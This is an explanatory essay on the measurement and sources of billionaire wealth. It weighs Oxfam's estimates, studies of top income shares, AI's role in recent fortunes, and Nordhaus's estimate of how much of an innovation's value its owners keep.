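Part of Oxfam's original complaint was that workers receive too little of the income the economy produces. Experts disagree more sharply about income. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Saez and Zucman tried to assign every dollar of American national income to somebody. They found that the top 1% received about 11% of it before tax in 1980 and about 20% in 2014. Gerald Auten and David Splinter tried to do the same in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) and found a share of about 14% for 2019. After taxes and government benefits, they put the share at about 9%, hardly different from the 1960s.

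A large part of the gap comes from income that people hide from the tax office. National accounts include an estimate of this income, but nobody knows exactly whose it is. In a hypothetical country, people declare $900 billion of income, of which the top 1% has $150 billion, and hide another $100 billion. If the top 1% hides income in proportion to what it declares, it has $16.7 billion of the hidden income and 16.7% of all income. If it has only $5 billion of the hidden income, its share of all income is 15.5%. Piketty and his colleagues assumed something close to proportional hiding. Auten and Splinter relied on random tax audits, which attribute more of the hidden income to people further down the income distribution. Critics reply that ordinary audits are more likely to detect a plumber's cash income than the income a rich family hides through offshore accounts and layered partnerships,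 which seems a fair objection.

The after-tax figures also depend on a judgement about who benefits from schools, roads and the army, which data cannot settle. Piketty, Saez and Zucman assigned most of this spending in proportion to income, which leaves inequality unchanged. Auten and Splinter assigned part of it equally per person, which raises the measured income of the poor.

Both teams find that the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income has risen since 1980. Their findings support the claim that the economy distributes income more unequally than it did, but the claim that policy did nothing to offset this is much less well supported.

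The largest fortunes hardly enter this debate because national income excludes unrealised gains. Both studies credit shareholders with a share of company profits, including profits the company keeps, but not with rises in the share price. Forbes estimated that Musk's wealth grew by half a trillion dollars in the year to March 2026, and none of that gain counts as income in either study. His share of SpaceX's 2025 loss would, if anything, lower his income. If investors came to expect much higher future profits, a country's top wealth shares could therefore soar while its top income shares stayed flat.

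### How much of the rise comes from AI?

Forbes' wealth editor, Chase Peterson-Withorn, credited an "AI-powered stock market boom" for the record list of 2026. The timing only partly supports this explanation. By Altrata's figures, the share of billionaire wealth held by people with more than $50 billion rose from 7.2% in 2017 to 17.4% in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off the AI boom in late 2022. The share was 16.3% in 2023 and rose to 27.2% in 2025, so about half of the increase since 2017 came before the boom. The Fed's data also show the top 0.1% beginning to pull away from other rich Americans in 2020.

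UBS identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who commit much of their money, expertise and time to ambitious ventures with very uncertain results. They hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4% of all billionaire wealth. AI accounts for nearly 40% of their wealth, or about $2.2 trillion, which is 11% of what all billionaires own.

UBS also reports that the group's wealth has grown by 19.3% a year since 2020, more than twice the rate for billionaires overall. Growth of 19.3% a year multiplies wealth by 2.9 over six years, so the group's wealth rose by $3.7 trillion, from about $1.9 trillion to $5.6 trillion. The wealth of all billionaires grew less than half as fast, so they gained at most $8.4 trillion together. If AI accounts for 40% of the group's gain, as it does of the group's wealth, it contributed about $1.5 trillion, or at least a sixth of the gain for all billionaires.

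The growth rate overstates the return on such ventures because anyone whose venture failed badly enough is no longer a billionaire and isn't in the group. Suppose 1,000 people with $2 billion each stake everything on risky ventures. Each has a 35% chance of multiplying the money by 2.88 in six years and a 65% chance of losing it all. At the end, about 350 people have $5.8 billion each, and their wealth has grown by 19.3% a year. The original 1,000 together have $2.02 trillion, barely more than the $2 trillion they started with. A researcher who looks only at the 350 would conclude that these ventures return 19.3% a year, when the average return was close to zero.

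Real moonshot investors rarely stake everything, so the true bias is in the same direction as in this example but smaller. Judy Spalthoff Montero, who worked on the UBS report, told Hong (2026, *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*) that such investments "could go to zero tomorrow". Because of this selection effect, the 19.3% describes the winners of these bets and does not show what the bets return on average, though the effect does not reduce the $5.6 trillion.

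The $2.2 trillion is uncertain for a different reason. People can be included in the group because of where they invest their money, regardless of how they made it. Hong gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who backs rockets and longevity research with a fortune from Amazon. This method can attribute to AI wealth that came from elsewhere. It can also miss wealth that AI created, such as when investors bid up an established company because they expect AI to raise its profits.

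Imberg and Shaban tried to measure that second effect through share prices. They took the 150 listed companies that contribute most to billionaire wealth and separated those that had invested at least $30 million in AI over five years from those that hadn't. The market value of the companies that had invested grew 23% faster over 2024 and 2025. But $30 million is a small sum for companies of this size, so the test may mainly separate technology firms from the rest. Causation could also run the other way, because a fast-rising share price makes it easier for a company to spend on AI. In *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026), Shaban warned against treating the figure as precise, because some billionaires built AI companies while others only used AI to cut costs.

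Even for a single company, estimates of how much value comes from AI depend on the forecast used. Morningstar attributed $16.50 of its $63-per-share valuation of SpaceX to AI, or 26%. If its figures for rockets, satellites and cash were right and AI explained the rest of the $135 offer price, AI's share would be 66%. Nobody can observe what these shares would cost without AI. A sixth is a reasonable starting estimate for AI's share of the gains since 2020, and its share of the gains since 2023 is probably much larger.

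### Who owns the AI companies?

A rise in an AI company's value makes a billionaire much richer only if that billionaire owns a large stake in it, and the share owned by billionaires varies widely among the main companies. Most of the stakes below date from 2025, and later share sales and funding rounds will have changed them somewhat. The SpaceX figures are from its listing in June 2026.

| Company | Founders | Other owners |
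|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (AI chips) | Jensen Huang, just under 4% | Mostly funds and the public; the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock hold about a sixth for their clients |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, roughly 11% together | Mostly funds and the public |
| Meta (Facebook) | Mark Zuckerberg, about 13% | Mostly funds and the public |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 36% | Early investors, staff, and buyers of the 4.9% sold at the listing |
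| OpenAI | No stake for chief executive Sam Altman in the 2025 restructuring | Microsoft about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation 26%, staff and other investors 47% |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, about 2% each by press estimates | Google about 14%, Amazon, other investors and staff |

If Nvidia gains $1 trillion in value, Huang becomes about $40 billion richer, while the same gain at SpaceX makes Musk $360 billion richer. Nvidia would have to be worth more than $16 trillion for Huang's stake to match the $643 billion that Musk's SpaceX shares were worth at the offer price. Founders tend to keep a large stake when they need less outside money early on or can put in their own, as Musk did after selling PayPal. AI laboratories need so much computing power that their founders have had to give up most of the ownership to investors.

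OpenAI is unusual because a charity owns a large part of it. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured. A person with that stake would have been among the richest in the world, but billionaire lists don't include the foundation, and its gains don't raise anyone's net worth.

The big technology companies also own stakes in the AI laboratories. Page and Brin together own roughly 11% of Alphabet, which owns about 14% of Anthropic, so they indirectly own about 1.5% of Anthropic, close to the stake of one of its founders. Lists of founders' shareholdings omit this indirect stake, although it affects Page and Brin's fortunes through Alphabet's share price.

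When Nvidia's market value rises by $1 trillion, roughly $960 billion of the gain goes to funds and the public rather than to Huang, and most of that goes to people who were already well off, in the United States and abroad. Many people with ordinary pensions own a little of Nvidia, but the Fed's accounts show that the richest 1% of Americans hold about half of the stocks and mutual funds that households own outside pension plans, while the bottom half of households holds about 1%. A rise at Nvidia creates fewer giant fortunes than a rise at SpaceX does, but it still widens the gap between those who own shares and those who don't.

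## Where does billionaire wealth come from, and does its source affect growth?

The failure argument depends on how the owners got their shares, which a list of shareholders doesn't show. The best-known attempt to sort the world's billionaire wealth by source is Oxfam's *Takers not makers* (2025), which attributes 36% to inheritance, 18% to monopoly and 6% to cronyism, meaning the influence of business owners over government policy in their own industry. Oxfam considers this combined 60% unearned. The calculation uses Forbes' list from early 2024, when the world's billionaires had $14.2 trillion. None of the 27 newer statistics listed in Oxfam's *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich* (2026) updates the 60%.

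### How Oxfam reached 60%

Didier Jacobs, an economist at Oxfam America, introduced the method in *Extreme Wealth is Not Merited* (2015), assigning each billionaire's whole fortune to a category. He counted a fortune as inheritance if Forbes listed its owner as an heir. He counted it as cronyism if it came from a state-dependent industry in a corruption-prone country, or from mining, oil or gas. He counted it as monopoly if it came mainly from information technology (IT), finance, health care or law, or if its owner was a chief executive who had neither founded nor inherited the company. Jacobs attributed 50% of billionaire wealth to inheritance or cronyism and another 15% to monopoly.

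For its 2025 estimate, Oxfam still counted heirs' fortunes whole, but it changed the treatment of self-made ones. It first divided the self-made billionaire wealth in each industry by the industry's value added, which is its yearly contribution to the world's economic output. It then labelled some industries as prone to monopoly and others as prone to cronyism, and treated most of the rest as competitive. In the competitive industries, self-made billionaire wealth averaged 6.9% of value added. Oxfam took this as the normal level and counted only the wealth above it:

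$$\text{excess} = \text{self-made billionaire wealth} - 0.069 \times \text{value added}$$

In the countries with detailed data, IT companies had a value added of $1,618 billion, and their self-made billionaires owned $1,573 billion. At the normal level of 6.9% of value added, they would have owned $112 billion, so the excess is $1,461 billion, or about 10% of all billionaire wealth. Information and communication companies in the remaining countries add 2.5 percentage points, and a category that consists largely of asset management adds 5, which brings the monopoly share to about 18%. The same calculation for banking, mining, property, metals and other industries that depend on the state gives the 6% for cronyism.

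Oxfam's table also shows that 64% of billionaire wealth is self-made. Defenders of billionaires could quote that figure as easily as critics quote the 60% that Oxfam considers unearned. The two figures add up to more than 100% because Oxfam counts 24% of billionaire wealth as both self-made and unearned.

### The objections

Critics attacked the 2015 method when Oxfam used it in its January 2018 report. In the Adam Smith Institute's *Oxfam don't have the monopoly on truth*, Sam Dumitriu accepts the figures for inheritance and cronyism but not the one for monopoly. He argues that some IT firms may have monopoly power, but that this doesn't justify counting every IT fortune as monopoly wealth. He also notes that Jacobs never claims these firms harm consumers.

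Jacobs bases his case on network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join. In an interview with Pizzigati, *What Do Our Wealthiest Deserve?* (2016), he compares an IT company to a mining company. Governments charge a mining company a royalty because, even if it is the best at digging, it did not create the gold. Similarly, he argues, people would want to be on whichever social network their friends use, so the winning firm collects value that would have existed anyway.

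The comparison is only partly convincing. Gold exists before anyone mines it, but a network of a billion users doesn't exist until a firm builds it. Whether Jacobs is right depends on whether a rival would soon have built much the same thing. We can't determine that, or whether a particular firm overcharges, from an industry label.

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, extends the criticism to the other two categories in *Oxfam is entitled to its own opinions. But not its own facts* (2018). He objects that Jacobs treats the possibility of cronyism in an industry as proof that every fortune in it is ill-gotten. The 2025 method only partly addresses this objection. In IT, subtracting the normal level removes just 7% of the self-made wealth, so nearly all of it still counts as monopoly wealth.

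Bourne also points out that an heir's whole fortune counts as inherited, however much it has grown since. Suppose someone inherits $1 billion and has $10 billion 20 years later. A passive investment returning 8% a year would have turned the $1 billion into $4.7 billion, so at most $5.3 billion could reflect the heir's own work. If such work accounted for a quarter of all heirs' wealth, the inherited share would fall from 36% to 27%, and Oxfam's total would fall to 51%. The classification can also understate inheritance, because a founder who began with $50 million from their parents can count as entirely self-made.

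### How far the total moves

Oxfam's published table makes it possible to recalculate the total under other rules. The results below are approximate.

| Rule | Share of billionaire wealth counted as unearned |
|---|---|
| Oxfam's estimate | 60% |
| Leave out the monopoly category | 42% |
| Treat the monopoly industries as competitive | 39% |
| Add retail, sport, broadcasting and film to the monopoly industries | 66% |
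| Count whole fortunes in monopoly and crony industries | 70% |

Accepting Dumitriu's objection in full lowers the figure from 42% to 39%. If IT and asset management are competitive, their fortunes belong in the average that defines the normal level. Including them raises that level from 6.9% to 10.8% of value added, which reduces the excess in the crony industries from 6% of billionaire wealth to about 3%.

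The 66% figure follows Oxfam's own suggestion that luxury retail, sports and films could also count as monopolistic because of network effects. The table counts all retail as monopolistic because Oxfam doesn't list luxury goods separately. The choice of labels can therefore change the total by 27 percentage points, even with the same data.

The labels also fit the data poorly. Oxfam took its list of crony industries from an index that The Economist published in 2014, and left out ports and airports for lack of data. If cronyism produced many billionaires, these industries should have far more self-made billionaire wealth for their size than competitive ones. But this wealth equals 8.9% of value added in the crony industries and 6.9% in the competitive ones. Basic metals (48.6%) and telecommunications (24.1%) are well above the normal level, but utilities (1.0%) are far below it. Most of manufacturing,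 which Oxfam calls competitive, has about as much for its size as mining, which Oxfam calls crony.

Classifying fortunes by industry excludes one of Oxfam's own examples of monopoly wealth. The summary of *Takers not makers* names Aliko Dangote, who has a near-monopoly on cement in Nigeria, as one of the men whose wealth comes from monopoly power. But cement-making is part of manufacturing, so a self-made fortune from it adds nothing to the 18%. The fortune of Jeff Bezos, the other example, counts only to the extent that Oxfam treats Amazon as an IT company rather than a retailer. The method therefore leaves out local monopolies like Dangote's and includes IT firms that have no monopoly.

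Rising share prices can also increase the estimate of monopoly wealth. If every technology fortune doubled because investors became more optimistic about AI, and nothing else changed, the monopoly share would rise from 18% to about 28% and the total to 65%, even though no firm had raised a price or shut out a rival. Technology fortunes have grown so much since early 2024 that an updated estimate would probably show more monopoly wealth whether or not competition had weakened.

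Naked Capitalism's *Oxfam Report on Rent Seeking Among the Top Wealthy Reinforces Neoliberal Shibboleths* (2016) agrees that much top wealth is rent but calls measuring it "an impossible exercise". Part of a cable bill, for example, pays for the service and a fair return on the cables, and part is overcharging. It is hard to separate the two even for one company, and Jacobs would have to do so for every industry. The website also complains that "finance" covers everything from ordinary bank accounts to speculative trading.

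Jacobs (2016) introduced the comparison with competitive industries in *They Don't Just Hide Their Money*. He acknowledges that the data don't allow anyone to compute rents "anywhere close to accurately", but still estimates that 74% of American billionaire wealth comes from rent. In competitive American industries, billionaire wealth equals 3% of value added. Jacobs applies that ratio to the entire economy and finds that American billionaires would have had $427 billion in 2012 instead of $1,626 billion. He adds that the true share of rent could be higher, since firms in supposedly competitive industries earn some rent too.

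The 36% for inheritance is thus a reasonable measure of how much wealth heirs hold. The other 24% shows that billionaire wealth is unusually large in a few industries, above all IT and asset management, but doesn't explain why. The 60% total is much weaker evidence of a failing economy than its precision suggests.

### What "self-made" includes

Other counts show a larger role for founders. UBS classed 74% of the 924 American billionaires in 2025 as self-made. The finance professors Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans who came from very rich families fell from 60% in 1982 to 32% in 2011, according to *Most Billionaires Are Self-Made, Not Heirs* (Sumo, 2025).

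In the European Union, by contrast, 69% of billionaire wealth comes from inheritance, according to an Oxfam press release republished as Sonnenseite's *Billionaire wealth in the EU surges by nearly €400 million per day*. The European figure is a share of wealth and the American one a share of people, so they are not directly comparable, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

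In the summer of 2026, The Economist's *The rise of the world's deserving rich, despite increasing anti-billionaire sentiment* reported that self-made entrepreneurs in competitive industries held half of all billionaire wealth for the first time. Its journalists listed about 7,000 people who had been billionaires at some point in the past 25 years. They counted a fortune as "uncompetitive" if the owner inherited it or made it mainly in industries such as gambling, construction, defence and raw materials. Heirs' share of billionaire wealth fell from nearly half in the early 2000s to about a quarter.

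That one-quarter share is well below Oxfam's 36%, and the growth of other fortunes is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Heirs had about $5.1 trillion in Oxfam's data. If they had gained nothing in the two years to March 2026, while the total on Forbes' list rose to $20.1 trillion, their share would have dropped to 25%. They surely gained something, so Forbes and Oxfam must also differ in whom they count as an heir. A widow who runs the family firm, or a son who turns one shop into a chain, could reasonably be counted as an heir or not.

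The Economist found that the self-made share rose even when technology was excluded. It credits a long boom in share prices, the spread of mobile internet and growth in China, where the number of billionaires rose from about 200 to about 800 in a decade. Some politically connected wealth shrank at the same time. The wealth of billionaires in the former Soviet countries has fallen from a peak of about $500 billion in 2008 to about $400 billion now, and property fortunes worldwide have lost a third of their value since 2018.

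A boom in share prices raises founders' wealth most, because they keep so much of it in one company. Heritage Foundation's *The Wealth of Billionaires* calculates that the ten richest men in 2024 held a median of about 89% of their wealth in companies they had built. The self-made share of billionaire wealth therefore rises and falls with share prices, even when nobody's past conduct has changed, so a rise caused by a boom is a poor reason to call the rich more deserving.

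Inheritances are growing as well. In 2025, UBS counted 196 new self-made billionaires and 91 new heirs. The heirs received a total of $297.8 billion, up from $218.9 billion a year earlier. UBS expects billionaires' children to inherit at least $5.9 trillion over the next 15 years. Those inheritances will tend to raise Oxfam's 60% figure, because Oxfam counts a founder's fortune as unearned once heirs inherit it, even though the firm behind it may be just as useful or harmful as before.

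"Self-made" also covers people who started from very different positions. It normally means that they did not inherit the fortune or the business, so it includes people whose parents paid for a good university and could support them if a first venture failed. It also includes the Russian oligarchs of the 1990s, who are poor evidence for the value argument because, by The Economist's account, they seized state assets during a period of violent chaos.

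In *Take a Moment to Feel the Pain of the Rich*, the geographer Danny Dorling replies to The Economist that no one has ever made a billion dollars alone. This is true, since every large firm needs workers, customers and public services. But so does a restaurant that earns its owner a modest living, so the point can't separate deserved fortunes from undeserved ones without some account of how much each person contributed.

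### When the owner dies

One way to measure an owner's contribution is to see what happens to the firm without them. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), by Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, uses American tax records to follow the profits of private firms after an owner dies unexpectedly or retires. It covers firms whose profits appear on the owners' personal tax returns. Profits should fall if they depend on the owner's skill, effort and contacts, but continue much as before under a new owner if they are a return on passive capital, such as buildings and machines.

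Profits also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the owner, so the economists needed to compare these firms with similar ones whose owners stayed. In an invented example, a firm earns $5 million a year before its owner dies and $2 million a year afterwards, while profits at similar firms rise from $5 million to $5.5 million. Without the death, the firm would probably have earned $5.5 million too, so the loss is $3.5 million, or 64% of its expected profit.

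Smith and his colleagues found that profits fell steeply after an owner's unexpected death and did not soon recover. They concluded that most of the profit these owners receive is a return to their own work and skill, rather than to the money invested in the firm. This counts strongly against the view that the rich live off dividends. The drop in profits is good evidence because an unexpected death, unlike a sale, is rarely the result of existing trouble in the business.

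But a fall in profit doesn't show that the owner's skill was useful to the public. When an owner who was good at winning contracts from an old friend in the town hall dies, the firm's profits fall just as they would after the loss of a brilliant engineer. So although the study separates working owners from passive ones, it doesn't show how much of the profit came from creating value and how much from rent.

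It also covers a different kind of rich person. Zidar and Zwick have since written a book about such owners, whose typical characters include a gutter seller in Texas and a toilet paper distributor in New Jersey, according to The Economist's *American capitalism is run by millionaires, not billionaires*. A regional distributor may depend on one person's contacts, but Walmart evidently did not, since it is still America's biggest retailer more than 30 years after Sam Walton died. The Economist puts his family's wealth at perhaps $500 billion.

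The profits of the largest firms can therefore outlive their founders. A defender can argue that Walton used his skill to build an organisation that no longer needed him, and that the later profits are a delayed reward for that work, while a critic can reply that the firm's size now protects it whoever owns it. The results for smaller firms don't settle this, because they show only what owners were still contributing when they died, not what they had contributed decades earlier.

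### Comparing countries

If great fortunes are a symptom of a failing economy, countries with more billionaire wealth should do worse in some measurable way. Sutirtha Bagchi and Jan Svejnar tested this for economic growth in *Does Wealth Inequality Matter for Growth?* (2015). They used Forbes' lists to measure billionaire wealth in each country relative to the size of its economy, and searched press reports to judge which billionaires owed their fortunes to political connections. In simplified form, they estimated:

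$$\text{growth} = a + b \times \text{connected wealth} + c \times \text{unconnected wealth} + \text{other factors}$$

The coefficient *b* is the change in growth associated with more politically connected billionaire wealth, and *c* is the change associated with more unconnected billionaire wealth. The other factors include income inequality and poverty. When Bagchi and Svejnar combined all billionaire wealth, more of it was associated with slower growth. When they separated the two kinds, politically connected wealth was associated with slower growth, and they found no clear effect for the rest.

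This supports a narrower claim than the slogan about every billionaire. If political connections do the damage, the most worrying part of Oxfam's 60% is the 6% from cronyism, which is the smallest and least certain of the three parts. Oxfam classifies by industry, while Bagchi and Svejnar classified person by person, so technology founders whom Oxfam puts under monopoly could well count as unconnected in Bagchi and Svejnar's data.

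The study has weaknesses. Many countries have few or no billionaires, so a handful of fortunes can determine a country's score. Classifying a fortune means judging from press reports whether its owner would have become a billionaire without political help, and newspapers report least on this where the government controls them. The study may have found no clear effect for politically unconnected wealth simply because it had too little data.

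Causation is uncertain as well. In a country where politicians control the courts, well-connected people can win lawsuits they should lose, and investors stay away because they can't rely on contracts. The corrupt courts cause both the fortunes of the well-connected and the slow growth. Those fortunes would still be a symptom in Oxfam's sense, but taking them away would not make the country grow faster unless someone also fixed the courts.

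In *Billionaires* (2013), Tino Sanandaji and Peter Leeson use self-made billionaires as a measure of entrepreneurship. They argue that the usual measure, self-employment, mostly captures small traders who will never build a large firm. Counting billionaires is a sensible way to find successful founders, but it can't show that those founders benefited everyone else, because it defines success as becoming rich.

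Such comparisons also have to allow for how rich a country already is. The Economist cites work by the Dutch economists Coen Teulings and Simon Toussaint that may explain why China gained so many billionaires as its growth slowed. In a poor country, even rapid growth leaves most large fortunes well short of a billion dollars. Once the country is richer, many fortunes are just under a billion, and modest growth carries them over. Economics from the Top Down's *Billionaires Are So Predictable* (2023) similarly predicts much of each country's billionaire count from the distribution of income alone.

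The slogan is hardest to defend in Sweden, which has many billionaires for its population but also generous public services and more equal incomes than the United States. Critics can still object that Swedish wealth is much more concentrated than Swedish incomes, or that the country would do even better with fewer great fortunes, but the second claim needs evidence beyond the number of rich Swedes.

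## How much of the value of an innovation do its owners keep?

Michael Strain's defence of billionaires relies on William Nordhaus's estimate, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that innovators keep 2.2% of the social gain from innovation. Other defenders of large fortunes use the same number. A 2022 Hoover Institution essay uses it to credit consumers with 98% of the gain since the Second World War. Nordhaus was writing about how much of the benefit of new technology becomes profit, not about billionaires. He wanted partly to judge whether the technology shares of the late 1990s had been worth their price.

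### The innovator's part of a cost saving

Nordhaus starts with a competitive industry in which firms sell a product for what it costs to make, including a normal return. An innovator then finds a cheaper method, keeps a fraction *a* of the saving as extra profit, and passes on the rest in a lower price. Suppose the product costs $100 to make and the new method cuts that cost to $90. An innovator who keeps 7% of the saving charges $90.70, earns 70 cents of extra profit on each unit, and saves customers $9.30.

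The extra profit then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a steady rate *d*. At 20% a year, the 70 cents becomes 57 cents after one year, 26 cents after five and 9 cents after ten. Customers gain whatever the innovator loses, so after ten years they pay $90.09.

At any moment an industry earns extra profit from many innovations, some new and some nearly worn out. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the total settles at:

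$$\frac{\text{extra profit}}{\text{costs}} = \frac{a\,h}{d - h}$$

Nobody can observe *a* directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from how profits respond to productivity. The larger the share of each saving that innovators keep, the more profits should rise when productivity grows quickly. He compared profit margins with the growth of multifactor productivity, using official data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He measured the profit margin as the income of capital owners divided by total costs. Multifactor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

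In one version of the test, a one-percentage-point increase in productivity growth was associated with a margin 0.39 points higher. When *h* is small, this slope is roughly *a*/*d* by the formula above, so *a* is about 0.39 × 20%, or 7.8%. (The paper prints a different formula for this step, apparently by mistake, but its results match *a*/*d*.) Nordhaus ran eight versions, using yearly data or ten-year averages and different forms of the equation. They gave values of *a* between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he took 7% as his central estimate.

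Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate based on how quickly owners stop renewing their patents, and notes that estimates for research spending range from 10% to 25%. A decay rate of 10% would lower *a* to between 1.5% and 5.2%, and one of 40% would raise it to between 14% and 21%. The choice has much less effect on total extra profit, because a large share that disappears quickly adds up to about as much as a small one that lasts.

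By these estimates, extra profit from innovation averaged only 3.8% of corporate profits over the period and added 0.19 percentage points to the yearly return on capital. Nordhaus wrote that American capitalism grinds these profits into "such a fine powder" that they barely show up in economy-wide data.

### From 7% to 2.2%

The 7% applies only to the first year of an innovation. Customers' share grows every year after that, so Nordhaus compared the present values of what innovators and customers gain over time. Assuming economic growth of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, he found that innovators keep 2.2% of the total benefit. His estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

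He doesn't print the formula for this last step, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose an innovation saves $1 in its first year, and the saving grows with the economy at rate *g* for ever. At a discount rate *r*, the whole stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*) today, by the same reasoning that values a company's profits. The innovator's part also shrinks at rate *d*, so it is worth *a*/(*r* − *g* + *d*). Dividing the second by the first gives:

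$$\text{innovator's share} = \frac{a\,(r-g)}{r-g+d}$$

With Nordhaus's numbers, *a* is multiplied by 0.07/0.27, or about 0.26. An *a* of 7% then gives 1.8%, a little below his result of 2.2%. He may have used the average of his eight estimates, 8.3%, which does give 2.2%. Across all the decay rates he tried, the reconstruction gives 0.6% to 3.1%, which is close to his calculation but not an exact match.

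The result of the reconstruction also depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with innovators, such as the discount rate. Lowering that rate to 5% reduces innovators' share from 2.2% to 0.8%, because customers' gains in the distant future count for more.

Another assumption, that customers' gains last for ever, works in the opposite direction. It implies that nobody else would ever have made the innovation. If someone else would have made it two years later, the innovator gave society only two years of savings, and the same profit is about a sixth of that benefit. With a five-year delay, it is about 7%. The earlier question of whether Jeff Bezos was replaceable therefore applies to Nordhaus's average too, and accounting for it could raise that average several times over.

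### What the 2.2% leaves out

In *What a Bargain!* (Cafe Hayek, 2004), the economist Don Boudreaux concluded that society pays "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of welfare from innovation. Tyler Cowen relayed this in *The returns from innovation* on Marginal Revolution. But the $2.20 covers only profit above the normal return. Society also pays for the researchers, the laboratories and a normal return to the investors who financed them.

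Nordhaus's estimate of *a* also leaves out steady monopoly profit, because he based it only on how profit margins rise and fall with productivity. A firm that overcharges by the same amount every year raises the average margin but doesn't cause that movement. His result therefore can't show that monopoly profits are small, and the size of those profits is what critics of large fortunes most want to know.

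The figure is also an average that may describe few firms. Nordhaus notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial fraction of the value of new products, while productivity in farming has grown very fast without high profits for farmers or the makers of their machines. Suppose 100 innovations bring equal benefits. If the owners of 95 keep 1% and the owners of the other five keep 25%, the average is 2.2%. Most of the billionaires would be owners of those five.

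A founder keeps less of an innovation's value than the firm's owners do together, because other shareholders own the rest of the firm. If Meta's owners kept 2.2% of the value of its innovations, Mark Zuckerberg's 13% stake would give him about 0.3%. This helps the defenders of extreme wealth, although estimating the size of a share doesn't settle the moral question of whether anyone deserves it.

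Business cycles and foreign trade both distort the data. In a recession, firms keep staff and machines that they aren't fully using, so measured productivity and profits fall together even though the technology is the same. Nordhaus attributes the failure of a more detailed version of his model, which gave nonsensical decay rates, to such cycles. The ten-year averages should smooth out most of this effect, and they gave slightly higher values of *a*, so cycles probably didn't inflate the main result. Trade distorts the data because American firms profit from their innovations abroad and American productivity benefits from foreign innovations. Nordhaus couldn't determine the direction of this distortion.

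Finally, the data end in 2001, three years before Facebook existed.

### A forecast about internet companies

Nordhaus used his estimate to test the share prices of the "new economy" of computers, software and communications. He assumed that these industries made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and that their productivity growth had jumped to 15% a year, creating about $75 billion of new benefits in the first year. If entrepreneurs could keep 90% of such benefits for a long time (a footnote gives this share as half), their companies would be worth $5.8 trillion more, which is close to the actual rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, the increase would be $410 billion, and more than nine-tenths of the actual rise would have had no basis in profits from innovation.

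He also thought that new-economy firms would find it harder than most to keep their gains. Good ideas attracted money easily, but others soon copied them. The online toy shop eToys looked like a great idea, but Toys "R" Us could quickly adopt it, and eToys went bankrupt in 2001. Three of the main new-economy industries together lost $8 billion in 2000. Information is also expensive to produce and cheap to copy, as the publishers of printed encyclopedias had discovered.

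In a 2005 revision, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus blamed the bubble on the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until others learned how and gold became cheap.

Share prices had already crashed by then, which fitted his argument. Later events fit it much less well. The ten largest American companies were worth $26.0 trillion on 29 October 2025, according to Voronoi (2026), and all were technology firms or Tesla except Berkshire Hathaway and the drug maker Eli Lilly. In July 2026 seven technology companies lost $787 billion of market value in a single day, as Revell (2026) reported in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*. Adjusted for the rough doubling of consumer prices since 2000, that loss was about as large as the entire gain Nordhaus thought innovation could justify. Profits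 have grown as well. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together reported net profits of about $220 billion for 2024.

These values don't refute the model on their own, because it concerns the innovators' share of the benefits, not the size of their profits. If the benefits were 20 times larger than Nordhaus assumed, a 7% share would be too. Much of today's value also comes from later inventions, such as smartphones and AI chips, and from huge investments that would earn a normal return in any industry. Some of it may be monopoly profit, which the model excludes, and some may be another bubble. The average can also be low despite a few very large winners, because other investors, such as those who backed eToys, lost their money.

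This defence has limits, though. Suppose that $13 trillion, half of the $26 trillion, is the present value of profits from innovation. If that were 2.2% of the benefits, the benefits would be worth about $590 trillion. The world economy produces somewhat less than $120 trillion a year, and at Nordhaus's growth and discount rates all its future output is worth around $1,700 trillion. The innovations of ten companies would have to account for about a third of that. Some benefits are not counted in output, but this is still very hard to believe. Either the owners keep much more than 2.2%, or much of the profit comes from something other than innovation, or the shares are worth far less than their price.

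Nordhaus was right about encyclopedias, which are now free to readers, but wrong about firms that had something harder to copy than information. A rival can write software like Facebook's, but it can't copy Facebook's network of billions of users. Where network effects protect a firm, its extra profit may decay much more slowly than 20% a year. In the reconstructed formula, lowering the decay rate to 5% raises the innovator's share from 2.2% to 4.8%. If the innovator also keeps half of the saving at the start, its share rises to 29%.

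### Paying people to give up free services

Nordhaus measured the benefits of innovation through output and prices, so his method largely misses free services. Economists can try to measure their consumer surplus instead, which is the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. People who use a free service don't reveal what they would have paid for it, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people online how much money would persuade them to go without one.

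The median American user would need $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, according to MIT Sloan's *Calculating economic well-being in the Information Age* (2019). For Facebook, the median was $40 to $50 a month. Some of the offers were hypothetical, but for others the researchers paid people who actually gave up the service. A later questionnaire, in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), creates real stakes more cheaply by giving one respondent in 200 the chance to be paid for leaving Instagram for a month, so everyone has a reason to answer truthfully.

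In Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), Cowen found the figure for search hard to believe, with good reason. The figures for the three services total $29,592 a year, more than many users could afford. People were asked what compensation they would demand, which their income doesn't limit. They also have little idea what a year without search would be like.

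Using these figures to defend a fortune raises a different problem, because the question is about losing every search engine at once. A person who would need $17,530 to give up all of them might switch from Google to a rival for a few dollars, so the value of search as a whole is a very poor guide to what Google's founders added.

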